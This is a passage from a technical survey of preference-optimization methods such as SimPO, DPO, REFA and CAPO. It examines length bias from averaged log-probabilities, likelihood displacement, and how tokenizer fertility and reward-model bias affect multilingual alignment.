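where $S$ is the summed log-probability and $n$ the number of tokens. Their evidence is a plot of answers in UltraFeedback, which shows the average uncertainty of two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, falling as length increases. The plot compares different answers, and long ones may be more predictable for other reasons, such as repetition or lists.

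They derive a lemma from the conjecture. The loss falls when a rejected answer becomes more uncertain, and shorter answers are more uncertain, so shortening a rejected answer lowers the loss. They conclude that training encourages the model to shorten rejected answers.

The signs are right, but the lemma treats length as something that training can change. The rejected answer is a fixed text in the dataset, so training can only change the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. Lowering the end token's probability makes the model less likely to stop at that point. Lowering the other tokens' probabilities frees probability at earlier positions, and some of it may go to the end token there. Early stopping is therefore a possible side effect, but the lemma doesn't establish it. Training in several rounds, with new answers each time, doesn't fix the proof, because each update still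 treats the sampled text as fixed.

### How averaging can still favor stopping

A different route from the same trend to short answers does work with fixed text. An averaged score gives each token of the chosen answer a weight of $1/n_w$ and each token of the rejected answer a weight of $1/n_l$. If $n$ includes the end token, as in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the net push on that token is roughly

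$$\frac{1}{n_w} - \frac{1}{n_l}.$$

With a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200, this is −0.0017, a very weak push against stopping. With a chosen answer of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 40, it is +0.075, a push toward stopping 45 times as strong. Reversing the labels on the short pair gives −0.075, so the pushes would cancel if the shorter answer were chosen half the time and every pair had the same weight.

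SimPO weights a pair differently depending on which answer won. Suppose the 10-token answer averages −1.2 and the 40-token answer −0.9, as the conjecture suggests. With $\beta$ at 2.5 and a target margin of 0.3, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.74 if the short answer won and 0.39 if the long one did. Training then pushes toward stopping more than against it, even if short and long answers win equally often. LN-DPO avoids this at the start of training, because subtracting the reference model's scores makes every margin zero.

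By this account, the danger is greatest when answers are short and the method has no reference model. It should be small for datasets like UltraFeedback, where answers are often hundreds of tokens long and the chosen answer is usually longer than the rejected one.

### REFA's end-token penalty

REFA, short for Reference-Free Alignment, uses several rated answers per prompt. It puts answers with above-average ratings in a group $Y^+$ and the rest in $Y^-$. Each answer's score $s(y)$ is $\beta$ times its average log-probability. If $E^+$ is the total of $e^{s(y)}$ over the first group and $E^-$ the total over the second, the loss is

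$$-\log \frac{E^+}{E^+ + c\,E^-} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{y} p_{\text{end}}(y)\,\max(0,\; n_{\max} - n_y).$$

With one answer in each group, the first term is SimPO's loss with a target margin of $\log c$. The second term is the new penalty, where $p_{\text{end}}(y)$ is the probability of the end token where answer $y$ ends, $n_y$ is the answer's length, and $n_{\max}$ is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt. If the longest answer has 300 tokens, a 60-token answer has a penalty of $240\lambda\,p_{\text{end}}(y)$, and the longest answer has no penalty.

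The penalty applies to both groups, so it also discourages the model from stopping at the end of a short answer that raters liked. Gupta and colleagues give another reason for the penalty, which is that people tend to write brief answers while users often want detailed ones. That reason concerns how long answers should be and would hold even if averaging caused no problem.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Weighted REFA also adjusts each score by how far the answer's rating is from the average.

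| Starting model | SimPO | REFA | Weighted REFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 21.5% | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3 Base | 22.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Mistral Instruct | 32.1% | 32.5% | – |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 44.7% | 49.7% | – |

Three rounds of training on fresh answers raised the Llama 3 Instruct result to 52.2%. Gupta and colleagues took SimPO's scores from the original paper. Besides the penalty, REFA differs from SimPO in learning from more answers per prompt and, for the Instruct models, using labels from a newer reward model. With better labels, SimPO reached 53.7% on Llama 3 Instruct in Meng and colleagues' tests.

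An experiment that varied only $\lambda$ on Mistral Base is more informative. A larger $\lambda$ made answers longer, and a moderate value, 0.00005, gave the best balance of length and win rate. This supports using the penalty to control length, but it supports the conjecture less strongly, because a penalty on stopping should lengthen answers whether or not averaging had shortened them.

Gupta and colleagues also tested penalties for other length goals. One penalty raises the end token's log-probability where answers end, which made outputs shorter. Another sets a length budget, such as 256 tokens, and discourages stopping before the budget while encouraging it afterwards. Strengthening this second penalty brought the average length closer to the budget, but very strict enforcement lowered the win rate.

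### SimPO's very short answers

The clearest case of overly short output comes from Lu and colleagues, who trained the small Pythia model on HH-RLHF dialogues and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's outputs with its outputs before preference training.

| Method | Dialogue wins | Dialogue tokens | Summary wins | Summary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
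| DPO | 74.49% | 250.07 | 60.98% | 53.80 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 86.12% | 41.29 | 45.68% | 41.43 |
| SimPO | 78.91% | 14.77 | 33.33% | 31.90 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 112.95 | 65.71% | 69.52 |

SimPO's dialogue answers averaged under 15 tokens but won more often than DPO's. In one example, the dataset's preferred answer was "I'll give you the links." and SimPO's was "Sure!" Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 favored such answers because it had to choose between two options.

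The competing answers may matter too. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens and DPO's averaged 250, so most of its answers ran to or near the limit. If the starting model also failed to stop, a judge could reasonably prefer a brief reply to a long ramble, but this is a guess because Lu and colleagues don't report how long the starting model's answers were. On summarization, where an answer has to contain specific information, SimPO lost two thirds of the comparisons, and some of its summaries were ungrammatical.

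SimPO's summaries were only six tokens shorter on average than the chosen summaries in Park and colleagues' data (31.9 versus 37.9). The poor win rate therefore probably reflects worse text as well as missing content, and the learning rate is a likely cause. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.000001. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained a smaller Pythia model with SimPO on TL;DR at the same rate, using five target margins. Every run over-optimized, meaning that quality fell as training continued, and larger margins made this worse. At a fifth of that rate, SimPO performed well.

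SimPO also doesn't shorten answers consistently. In Meng and colleagues' tests, it made them longer for three of four models. Lu and colleagues' own runs on UltraFeedback raised Tulu 2's average from 262 to 336 tokens and lowered Llama 3's from 421 to 375. The SimPO model that Meng and colleagues released averaged 387. Replies as short as "Sure!" seem to come from a combination of short training answers, a small model and aggressive settings, though no experiment has separated these factors.

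### Likelihood displacement

SimPO's loss depends on the difference between two scores, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Suppose a chosen and a rejected answer both start with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and training lowers them to −1.3 and −1.9. With $\beta$ at 2, the margin before subtracting SimPO's target rises from 0 to 1.2, but the probability of a 100-token chosen answer falls by a factor of $e^{30}$. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it can also happen with DPO.

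The lost probability has to go to other texts, possibly including early-ending answers, and the loss function doesn't control which ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general problem with three possible answers, A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. If training lowers A to 0.2 and B to 0.25, the ranking is correct, but C rises to 0.55 even though no rater saw it. If A and B instead kept their total of 0.7, C would stay at 0.3.

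They add a penalty that discourages changes in this total. To keep long answers from having a negligible effect, they first turn each average log-probability into a per-token probability, $\bar p = e^{S/n}$:

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar p_w + \bar p_l}{\bar p_w^{\,\text{ref}} + \bar p_l^{\,\text{ref}}}\right)^2.$$

In the earlier pair of 100 and 200 tokens, the reference model's total is 0.28 + 0.35 = 0.64 after rounding, and the policy's is 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.67. The policy's total is 5% higher, so the penalty pushes both answers down slightly.

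However, keeping this total constant doesn't conserve probability. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) points out that an averaged score is no longer a true probability. In the example, the actual probability of the chosen answer has grown about 400-fold, not by 5%. There is also no general reason for the pair's total to stay fixed. If both answers are much better than what the model usually writes, the ideal policy from DPO's derivation would make both more probable. The penalty is best understood as a way to limit drift, and the case for it depends on its results.

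Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback, each with and without the penalty. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the change from the starting model in average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Starting model | Method | Win rate, without → with | Benchmark change, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO | 23.7% → 25.5% | −2.8 → −1.0 |
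| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 26.3% → 26.1% | −3.3 → −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | 21.7% → 25.0% | −3.3 → +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SimPO | 26.7% → 25.5% | +1.1 → +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B | DPO | 9.0% → 9.9% | −1.6 → +0.7 |
| OLMo 7B | SimPO | 5.2% → 8.7% | −0.7 → −4.8 |

DPO improved on both measures for all three models, while SimPO's results were mixed. The DPO comparison overstates the effect of the penalty, because the penalized version also averages the log-ratios and was tuned over five times as many combinations of settings. In a separate test of averaged DPO with and without the penalty, the gains were smaller, between 0.7 and 1.9 points. These gains are uncertain, because the penalized method's win rates differ by up to 4.4 points between that test and the main results.

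Another remedy is to add an imitation term, but its effects vary widely. In Im and colleagues' experiments, adding one to DPO cut the length-controlled win rate on Llama 3.1 from 21.7% to 4.1%, but Lu and colleagues saw a drop from only 23.2% to 20.6% on Llama 3. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more general averaged loss with an optional term for each answer's own score. This term can keep probabilities from drifting.

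### A few tokens carry much of the change

Im and colleagues also found that in Llama 3.1 trained with DPO, most token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in each answer was typically around −10. A token with a log-ratio of −10 is about 22,000 times less probable than before DPO.

Their counts for the other two models allow an estimate of how much such outliers matter. Under DPO, tokens with log-ratios below −2 made up 4.9% of tokens for Mistral and 1.8% for OLMo. In both models, these tokens' log-ratios add up to about 68% of the net fall in log-probability. The share is this high partly because gains and losses among the remaining tokens cancel. Still, it helps explain how a model can write better answers while the chosen answers in its training data become much less probable, because most tokens in those chosen answers have barely changed in probability.

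Many outliers are ordinary tokens such as full stops, commas, "the" and newlines. Newlines made up 19% of OLMo's outliers under DPO. The end token occurs only once per answer but made up 3.6% of them, well above its share of the text. A less probable end token makes answers longer, the opposite of the shortcut Gupta and colleagues describe.

Averaging makes an outlier token matter more in a short answer than in a long one. A token with a log-ratio of −10 lowers a summed score by 10 at any length, but it lowers the average by 1 in a 10-token answer and by 0.1 in a 100-token answer. A single token can therefore decide how a short answer ranks.

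Im and colleagues attribute the outliers to gradients that are inversely proportional to a token's probability, which would make very unlikely tokens dominate. This exaggerates the effect, much as the derivative argument exaggerates DPO's length sensitivity. With a softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and almost 1 for a very unlikely one. The unlikely token's gradient is therefore about ten times larger in this case, rather than millions of times larger.

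The penalty moved the most extreme log-ratios closer to zero in Llama 3.1. In Mistral, the average outlier under DPO moved further from zero, from −4.1 to −6.0. The penalized run also used three times the learning rate, which may explain the difference.

### Training without a reference model

Çağatan and Akgün connect SimPO to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random instead of for staying close to a reference model. The objective is

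$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of randomness. Its ideal policy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. Following the same steps as DPO's derivation gives a score of $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is SimPO's score without averaging or a target margin. The derivation doesn't produce either of these. Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions.

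They then tested the objective in online training, where the model writes new summaries and a reward model scores them. Longer answers would collect more of the entropy bonus, so they averaged it over the tokens:

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{n}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR. At a learning rate of 0.000001, where ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty works well, the entropy version over-optimized at every coefficient they tried. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest did about as well with no entropy bonus, so the bonus didn't cause the stability. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at all six coefficients, even after they halved the rate again.

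The likely reason is that a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows as the model's answers become less probable, so it can reward further drift. Reversing the bonus's sign stabilized the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each setting had only one run, and all the experiments used one task and one model family.

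SimPO avoids some of this danger because it trains on a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a low learning rate and a moderate target margin partly replace the reference model. This fits their SimPO runs on TL;DR, where whether training succeeded depended on the learning rate.

### Warning signs during training

The margin and the loss can both look healthy while a model deteriorates, so developers need other measurements:

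- **The chosen answers' log-probability.** Some decline is common in successful runs. A steep fall while the margin keeps growing is a reason to stop and lower the learning rate.
- **The lowest token log-ratio in each answer.** An average can hide a few extreme tokens. If newlines or end tokens are among them, formatting or stopping may be about to change.
- **The end token's probability before the end of an answer.** Measuring it after each sentence of held-out answers can reveal early stopping, which a measurement at the final position alone would miss.
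- **The distribution of output lengths.** A mean can hide a mixture of tiny answers and answers that hit the generation limit. Gupta and colleagues observed distributions with two peaks when they applied one token budget to prompts that needed different lengths.
- **Drift between checkpoints.** In Çağatan and Akgün's entropy runs, the KL divergence between successive policies kept rising, even in some runs that looked fine early on. The entropy bonus fell in stable runs and rose in those that over-optimized.
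- **Samples from tasks that need specific content.** "Sure!" can win a comparison between chat replies, but a summary that short would plainly fail.

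## Tokenizer choice and multilingual data

Averaging divides an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. Suppose two models with different tokenizers each give the same Greek answer a total log-probability of −300. If one tokenizer splits the answer into 229 tokens and the other into 573, the average log-probabilities per token are −1.31 and −0.52.

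These token counts are realistic for a 100-word answer. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) measured 2.29 tokens per Greek word with Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer and 5.73 with Qwen3's.

In practice, the total log-probability of a text also changes a little with the tokenizer. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, trained small models that differed only in their tokenizer. On a set of parallel texts, one tokenizer used 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and a corrected version used 1.58. After training with equal compute, the models' total log-probabilities for held-out Nepali text differed by only 4.4%, in favor of the corrected version. If the tokenizers split the held-out text at these same rates, the better model's average log-probability per token was about 2.9 times as far below zero, so comparing averages would make it look much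 worse.

### The same content in two languages

A single model's tokenizer may need far more tokens for one language than for another. Suppose a chosen answer takes 100 tokens in English and its translation takes 300, and the model gives each a total log-probability of −150. The averages per token are −1.5 and −0.5. Suppose also that the rejected answer in each language has the same length as the chosen one and a total of −180. The chosen answer then leads by 30 in both languages.

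SimPO multiplies the gap between the averages by $\beta$ and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the two pairs compare as follows.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each answer | 100 | 300 |
| Gap in total log-probability | 30 | 30 |
| Average, chosen and rejected | −1.5 and −1.8 | −0.5 and −0.6 |
| Gap in averages | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| SimPO margin | −0.4 | −0.8 |
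| Pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Total gap needed for a margin of zero | 50 | 150 |

The last row comes from setting the margin to zero, which requires a total gap of $n\gamma/\beta$ for answers of $n$ tokens. The required gap is therefore three times as large in the other language.

The pair in the other language gets a slightly larger weight but has a smaller gradient. Each answer's total enters the gradient with a factor of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)/n$, which is 0.012 in English and 0.0046 in the other language. If the totals respond equally to a change in the model's parameters, the English pair affects the model 2.6 times as much. A summed score would give both pairs the same margin and the same effect.

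This imbalance probably makes the model learn the raters' preferences faster in English than in the other language. It isn't yet a preference for English, because both answers in each pair are in the same language, so the pair can't teach the model which language to use.

### Testing the assumptions

The example assumes that translations have equal totals, that the two answers in a pair have equal token counts, and that a gap of 30 reflects the same strength of preference in both languages. It also assumes the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for all languages.

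Equal total log-probabilities across languages are unrealistic. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probabilities of the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The totals varied by a factor of 2.6 between languages, while the averages per token were nearly the same. The researchers explain that text in a less familiar language is harder for a model to predict but is also split into more tokens, and the two effects roughly cancel in the average.

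A more realistic version of the example would therefore give the 300-token answer a total of −450, with the same average as in English. What happens next depends on the gap between chosen and rejected answers:

- If the gap grows with the token count, from 30 to 90, the averages are −1.5 and −1.8 in both languages. SimPO treats the pairs alike, and a summed score gives the other language a margin three times as large.
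- If the gap stays at 30, the SimPO margins are −0.4 and −0.8, as before, and a summed score treats the pairs alike.

So neither kind of score is neutral between languages in general. Which one comes closer depends on how the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores changes with the number of tokens, and Zhou and colleagues measured totals, not gaps. If the chosen answer is better because the rejected answer has one wrong word, the gap may depend little on how many tokens the rest of the text needs. But if the answers differ throughout, more tokens may mean a larger gap.

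In DPO, every pair starts with a margin of zero, regardless of language. During training, the drift described earlier can add up faster in languages that need more tokens per answer.

### Fertility in current tokenizers

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word. Ovcharov measured it for six tokenizers on parallel news texts in 25 European languages. The selected results below show the range.

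| Language | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Spanish | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Finnish | 2.99 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |
| Maltese | 3.10 | 2.61 | 3.39 |

Tokenizer choice hardly affects the token count for English but changes it by a factor of 2.5 for Greek. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee low fertility. Qwen3's tokenizer has about 151,000 entries and splits the Ukrainian word for "entrepreneurship" into nine tokens, while the Llama 3.3 tokenizer, with 128,000 entries, splits it into three.

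Some South Asian languages fare worse. In tests by Regmi and colleagues, GPT-4o's tokenizer used 2.32 tokens per Nepali word, Llama 3's used 3.76, DeepSeek-V3's used 4.29 and Qwen2.5's used 6.57. All four used between 1.23 and 1.26 tokens per English word.

Fertility is only a rough guide to the ratio of token counts in the worked example, because languages use different numbers of words for the same content. Finnish often expresses in one word what English says in several, so its fertility overstates how many extra tokens it needs. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so fertility is undefined until someone decides what counts as a word. Counting tokens in whole parallel texts gives the actual ratio.

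### Tokenizer design and scarce training data

High fertility has at least two causes, which need different remedies. A tokenizer's training data may include too little text in a language for the tokenizer to learn common words, or the tokenizer may have a rule that prevents it from learning them.

Regmi and colleagues found such a rule by accident while building a tokenizer for Nepali and English, when adding more Nepali text didn't lower the tokenizer's fertility. Many tokenizers cut text into pieces before byte-pair encoding merges characters, and merges never cross the cuts. A widely copied rule from GPT-2 defines a word as an unbroken run of letters. Devanagari, the script used for Nepali and Hindi, represents most vowels with marks attached to consonants, and Unicode doesn't class these marks as letters. The rule therefore cuts a word at every vowel mark. The name of the Nepali language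 has six characters in Devanagari, three of them vowel marks, and the rule cuts it into six pieces.

The number of pieces sets a minimum for the number of tokens. If $P(s)$ is the list of pieces for a text $s$ and $T(s)$ the final list of tokens, then

$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|$$

for any vocabulary size and any amount of training text. With the GPT-2 rule, this minimum is 4.67 tokens per Nepali word. Allowing marks inside words lowers it to 1.14.

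To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of scarce data, the researchers trained tokenizers with both versions of the rule while raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95%. Fertility changed by 1.7% with the old rule and by 33.9% with the corrected one. At a 50% share, the correction reduced Nepali fertility from 4.78 to 1.58 and raised English fertility by 2.1%, because Nepali words took up some of the vocabulary. In similar experiments, fertility fell by factors of 2.5 to 3.9 in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam.

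The old rule still appears in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that the researchers could classify. It doesn't explain every high token count. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer already allows marks inside words and still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which the researchers attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text. The rule has no effect on Cyrillic, so Ukrainian's high fertility must have another cause. Ovcharov suggests that Ukrainian is underrepresented in the training data, since related languages such as Polish and Czech need fewer tokens.

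Scarcity can also affect the model separately from the tokenizer, since the two often learn from different mixtures of text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tracks each language's share of the two mixtures separately and trains a 1.27-billion-parameter model for each tokenizer, keeping the model's own training data fixed. Most comparisons of finished models can't separate the two effects. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) related fertility to test accuracy in 16 African languages, for ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, though only 12 of the trends remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The researchers note that languages with high fertility also tend to have less training data, and that they didn't separate the two factors.

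Low fertility doesn't guarantee a good model either. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, fine-tuned three models on Nepali written in Latin letters. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest fertility and the worst results on every measure, but it was also the smallest model and had been trained on the least text before fine-tuning. Poor results in a high-fertility language are therefore weak evidence of a scoring artifact, since a model that is weak in the language would do poorly under any scoring method.

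### CAPO's case against averaging

In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) removed averaging from a preference method because, they argue, averaging unfairly penalizes languages with longer tokenizations.

This claim is partly right in the worked example with equal totals. The longer tokenization shrinks the gap between the two answers and makes SimPO's target harder to reach, so the model learns less from the pair. But the answer's own score is higher, at −0.5 compared with −1.5 in English, so the claim is backwards if "penalty" means a lower score. If both totals and gaps grow with the token count, averaging removes the imbalance.

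They also argue that DPO favors languages with shorter tokenizations. For example, they say that a similar pair of responses would have a larger reward difference in English than in Nepali, but they report no measurement of this. If the English and Nepali pairs had the same total log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model, their reward differences would be equal. If reward differences grew with token count, the Nepali pair would have the larger one because it has more tokens.

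Their alternative, CAPO, drops both the reference model and averaging, and adds a ratio of the two totals:

$$m_{\text{CAPO}} = \beta\,(S_w - S_l) + \alpha\,\frac{S_w}{S_l}.$$

A ratio of the two answers' total log-probabilities is attractive for multilingual data because multiplying both totals by the same number leaves it unchanged. However, log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is larger when the chosen answer is less probable, although the researchers describe it as growing when the chosen answer is ahead. Totals of −150 for the chosen answer and −180 for the rejected one give 0.83, and swapping them gives 1.2. With the researchers' settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the added ratio term works against the main one. For two equally probable answers, the terms' effects on training cancel when both totals are −20, and training favors the rejected answer when the totals are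 closer to zero, as they might be for a short translated sentence. The ratio term also adds about 2 to the margin of any pair with similar totals, which lowers the training loss without any learning.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 800 training pairs. Each pair contained a machine translation from English and a version corrected by a person, which was the chosen answer. The table shows scores out of 10 assigned by GPT-4 Turbo on a multilingual version of MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts.

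| Language | Before training | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO has the best average, but the results by language don't fit the argument against averaging. SimPO trailed CAPO most in English, by 1.34 points, although English has the shortest tokenization of the European languages here. SimPO also beat CAPO in German and Spanish. Each score is based on only 80 prompts, and the experiment didn't test CAPO with averaging or SimPO without it, so it can't show what averaging contributed.

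Pokharel and colleagues also report that CAPO ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one about 16% more often than DPO does. They calculated this from the trained models' log-probabilities without subtracting the reference model's. CAPO trains the log-probabilities directly, while DPO trains only their change from the reference model, so the measure favors CAPO.

### A length penalty for each language

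Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, use a model trained with DPO in English to label answers in other languages. The method works in rounds:

1. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French.
2. Its implicit reward scores each answer. For this step, an English version of the prompt replaces the original, with an instruction to answer in the target language.
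3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO and an imitation term.

The score in step 2 includes a length penalty, where $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English prompt:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{en}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{en}})} - \alpha_\ell\,|y|.$$

The researchers set $\alpha_\ell$ separately for each language $\ell$, choosing the value that brings the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers closest together. This suits languages with different fertility, since a fixed penalty per token would penalize the same content more in a language that needs more tokens. The penalty is likely to be useful here because the model is scoring its own writing, and each additional token of that writing tends to raise the implicit reward, as an earlier section explained.

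One round of training with and without the penalty gave these averages over the five languages.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 12.27% | 13.71% | 1,695 |
| Without the penalty | 14.25% | 23.07% | 2,474 |
| With the penalty | 16.52% | 21.86% | 2,024 |

The penalty removed more than half of the growth in length and raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.3 points, but the raw win rate fell by 1.2 points. Other length corrections also produce this disagreement between the two measures. The penalty affects only which answers become chosen and rejected, and the DPO loss still uses the plain sum, so the test shows the value of correcting the labels for length. It doesn't compare a separate penalty for each language with one shared penalty, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adjusting for each language.

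Using English prompts also improved the labels. The researchers checked 100 pairs per language against GPT-4o's choices. Average agreement was 66% with English prompts, 59% with prompts in the answer's own language, and 52% when the model first translated the answers into English. After two rounds, the average length-controlled win rate rose to 18.24%.

### Language bias in reward models and judges

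Separate reward models don't add up token scores, but their scores can still vary with language. Zhou and colleagues gave four reward models and four prompted judge models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81. English had the lowest average, and Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top. The prompted judges' scores differed across languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

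This bias is easy to miss, because the usual test asks only whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Suppose a reward model adds a constant $b_\ell$ to every score in language $\ell$. For two answers in the same language with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the difference is

$$(q_1 + b_\ell) - (q_2 + b_\ell) = q_1 - q_2,$$

so the ranking test can't detect the constant. It appears when developers accept all answers above a single threshold. On safety questions, one of the reward models ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. At the same threshold, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

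Tokenization is probably not the main cause of the score differences between languages. Languages whose answers had lower total log-probabilities received higher scores, which might suggest an effect of token counts, but measures of uncertainty that don't use token probabilities showed the same pattern. Within a single language, less probable answers often received lower scores, the opposite of the pattern across languages. Language also still predicted the score after the researchers accounted for log-probability.

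Other studies find different biases. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judge models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer written in different languages. Most of the judges favored English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favored English, some favored the other language, and the rest varied. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that a reward model based on Qwen scored most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while models based on Llama and Gemma leaned toward English. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and on how the test presents the answers.

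*Fairness or Fluency?* also tested whether judges simply prefer text they find predictable. It measured predictability by perplexity, which is $e^{-S/n}$ for an answer with total log-probability $S$ and $n$ tokens. Lower perplexity correlated with stronger preference (about −0.3 to −0.4), but language had an effect beyond what perplexity explained. Perplexity is a weaker control than it looks, because it depends on the average log-probability per token. If these averages are nearly the same across languages, as Zhou and colleagues found, perplexity may miss much of a judge's unfamiliarity with a language.

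### Can training change the language of answers?

Preference pairs that compare answers in two languages could teach a model to prefer one language. In the worked example with equal totals, the English answer averages −1.5 per token and its translation −0.5. If raters chose the English version, SimPO's margin is 2 × (−1.0) − 1 = −3 and the pair's weight is 0.95. If they chose the translation, the margin is +1 and the weight is 0.27. Even if raters chose each version equally often, the first training steps would push the model toward English. If the averages were equal, both pairs would have the same weight.

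Preference labels can have a much more obvious effect than the tokenizer. *CroCo* (2026) trained models with DPO on pairs whose chosen and rejected answers could be in different languages. Writing the prompt in the rejected answer's language lowered performance in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French. Assigning prompt languages at random lowered it in five. When only the rejected answer matches the prompt's language, the pair rewards the model for not answering in the user's language, regardless of the tokenizer.

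Zhou and colleagues warn that RLHF could teach a model to switch languages to earn a higher reward. That is plausible, but their tests translated the question along with the answer, so they don't show that a reward model would score a Hindi answer to an English question higher than an English one. The judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* compared answers in two languages to the same question, and most would have discouraged switching when the question was in English.

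A model may also answer in the wrong language before preference training begins. In experiments by Pant and colleagues, the task called for romanized Nepali, but between 54% and 92% of answers from models that had not yet been fine-tuned looked like English. Any measurement of language drift needs this starting rate of wrong-language answers as a baseline.

There is no direct evidence that tokenization causes a trained preference for one language. None of these experiments trains otherwise identical models on the same preference pairs with different tokenizers, and none isolates the effect of averaging in multilingual data. The arithmetic shows how an effect could arise, and the fertility figures show that token counts differ enough for it to matter. Researchers could test this properly with matched models like those of Regmi and colleagues. They could train both models on the same Nepali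 and English pairs, once with summed scores and once with averaged scores, and compare what each model learned in each language.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens makes the divisor independent of the tokenizer, but it still depends on the language. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses one byte for each basic Latin letter, two for a Greek or Cyrillic letter, and three for a Devanagari or common Chinese character.

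Suppose the English answer in the worked example has 400 characters, its translation into a language written in Devanagari also has 400, and its Chinese translation has 130. The total gap between the chosen and rejected answers is 30 in each language. If we ignore spaces and punctuation, the gaps per unit are as follows.

| Divisor | English | Devanagari | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 30 |
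| Characters | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.23 |
| Bytes | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.077 |

Dividing by characters gives English and the Devanagari text the same gap but triples the gap in Chinese. Dividing by bytes makes the English and Chinese gaps nearly equal but shrinks the Devanagari gap to a third, as dividing by 300 tokens did. This penalty is realistic, since Regmi and colleagues' figures imply that a Nepali word takes about 18 bytes and an English word about 6.

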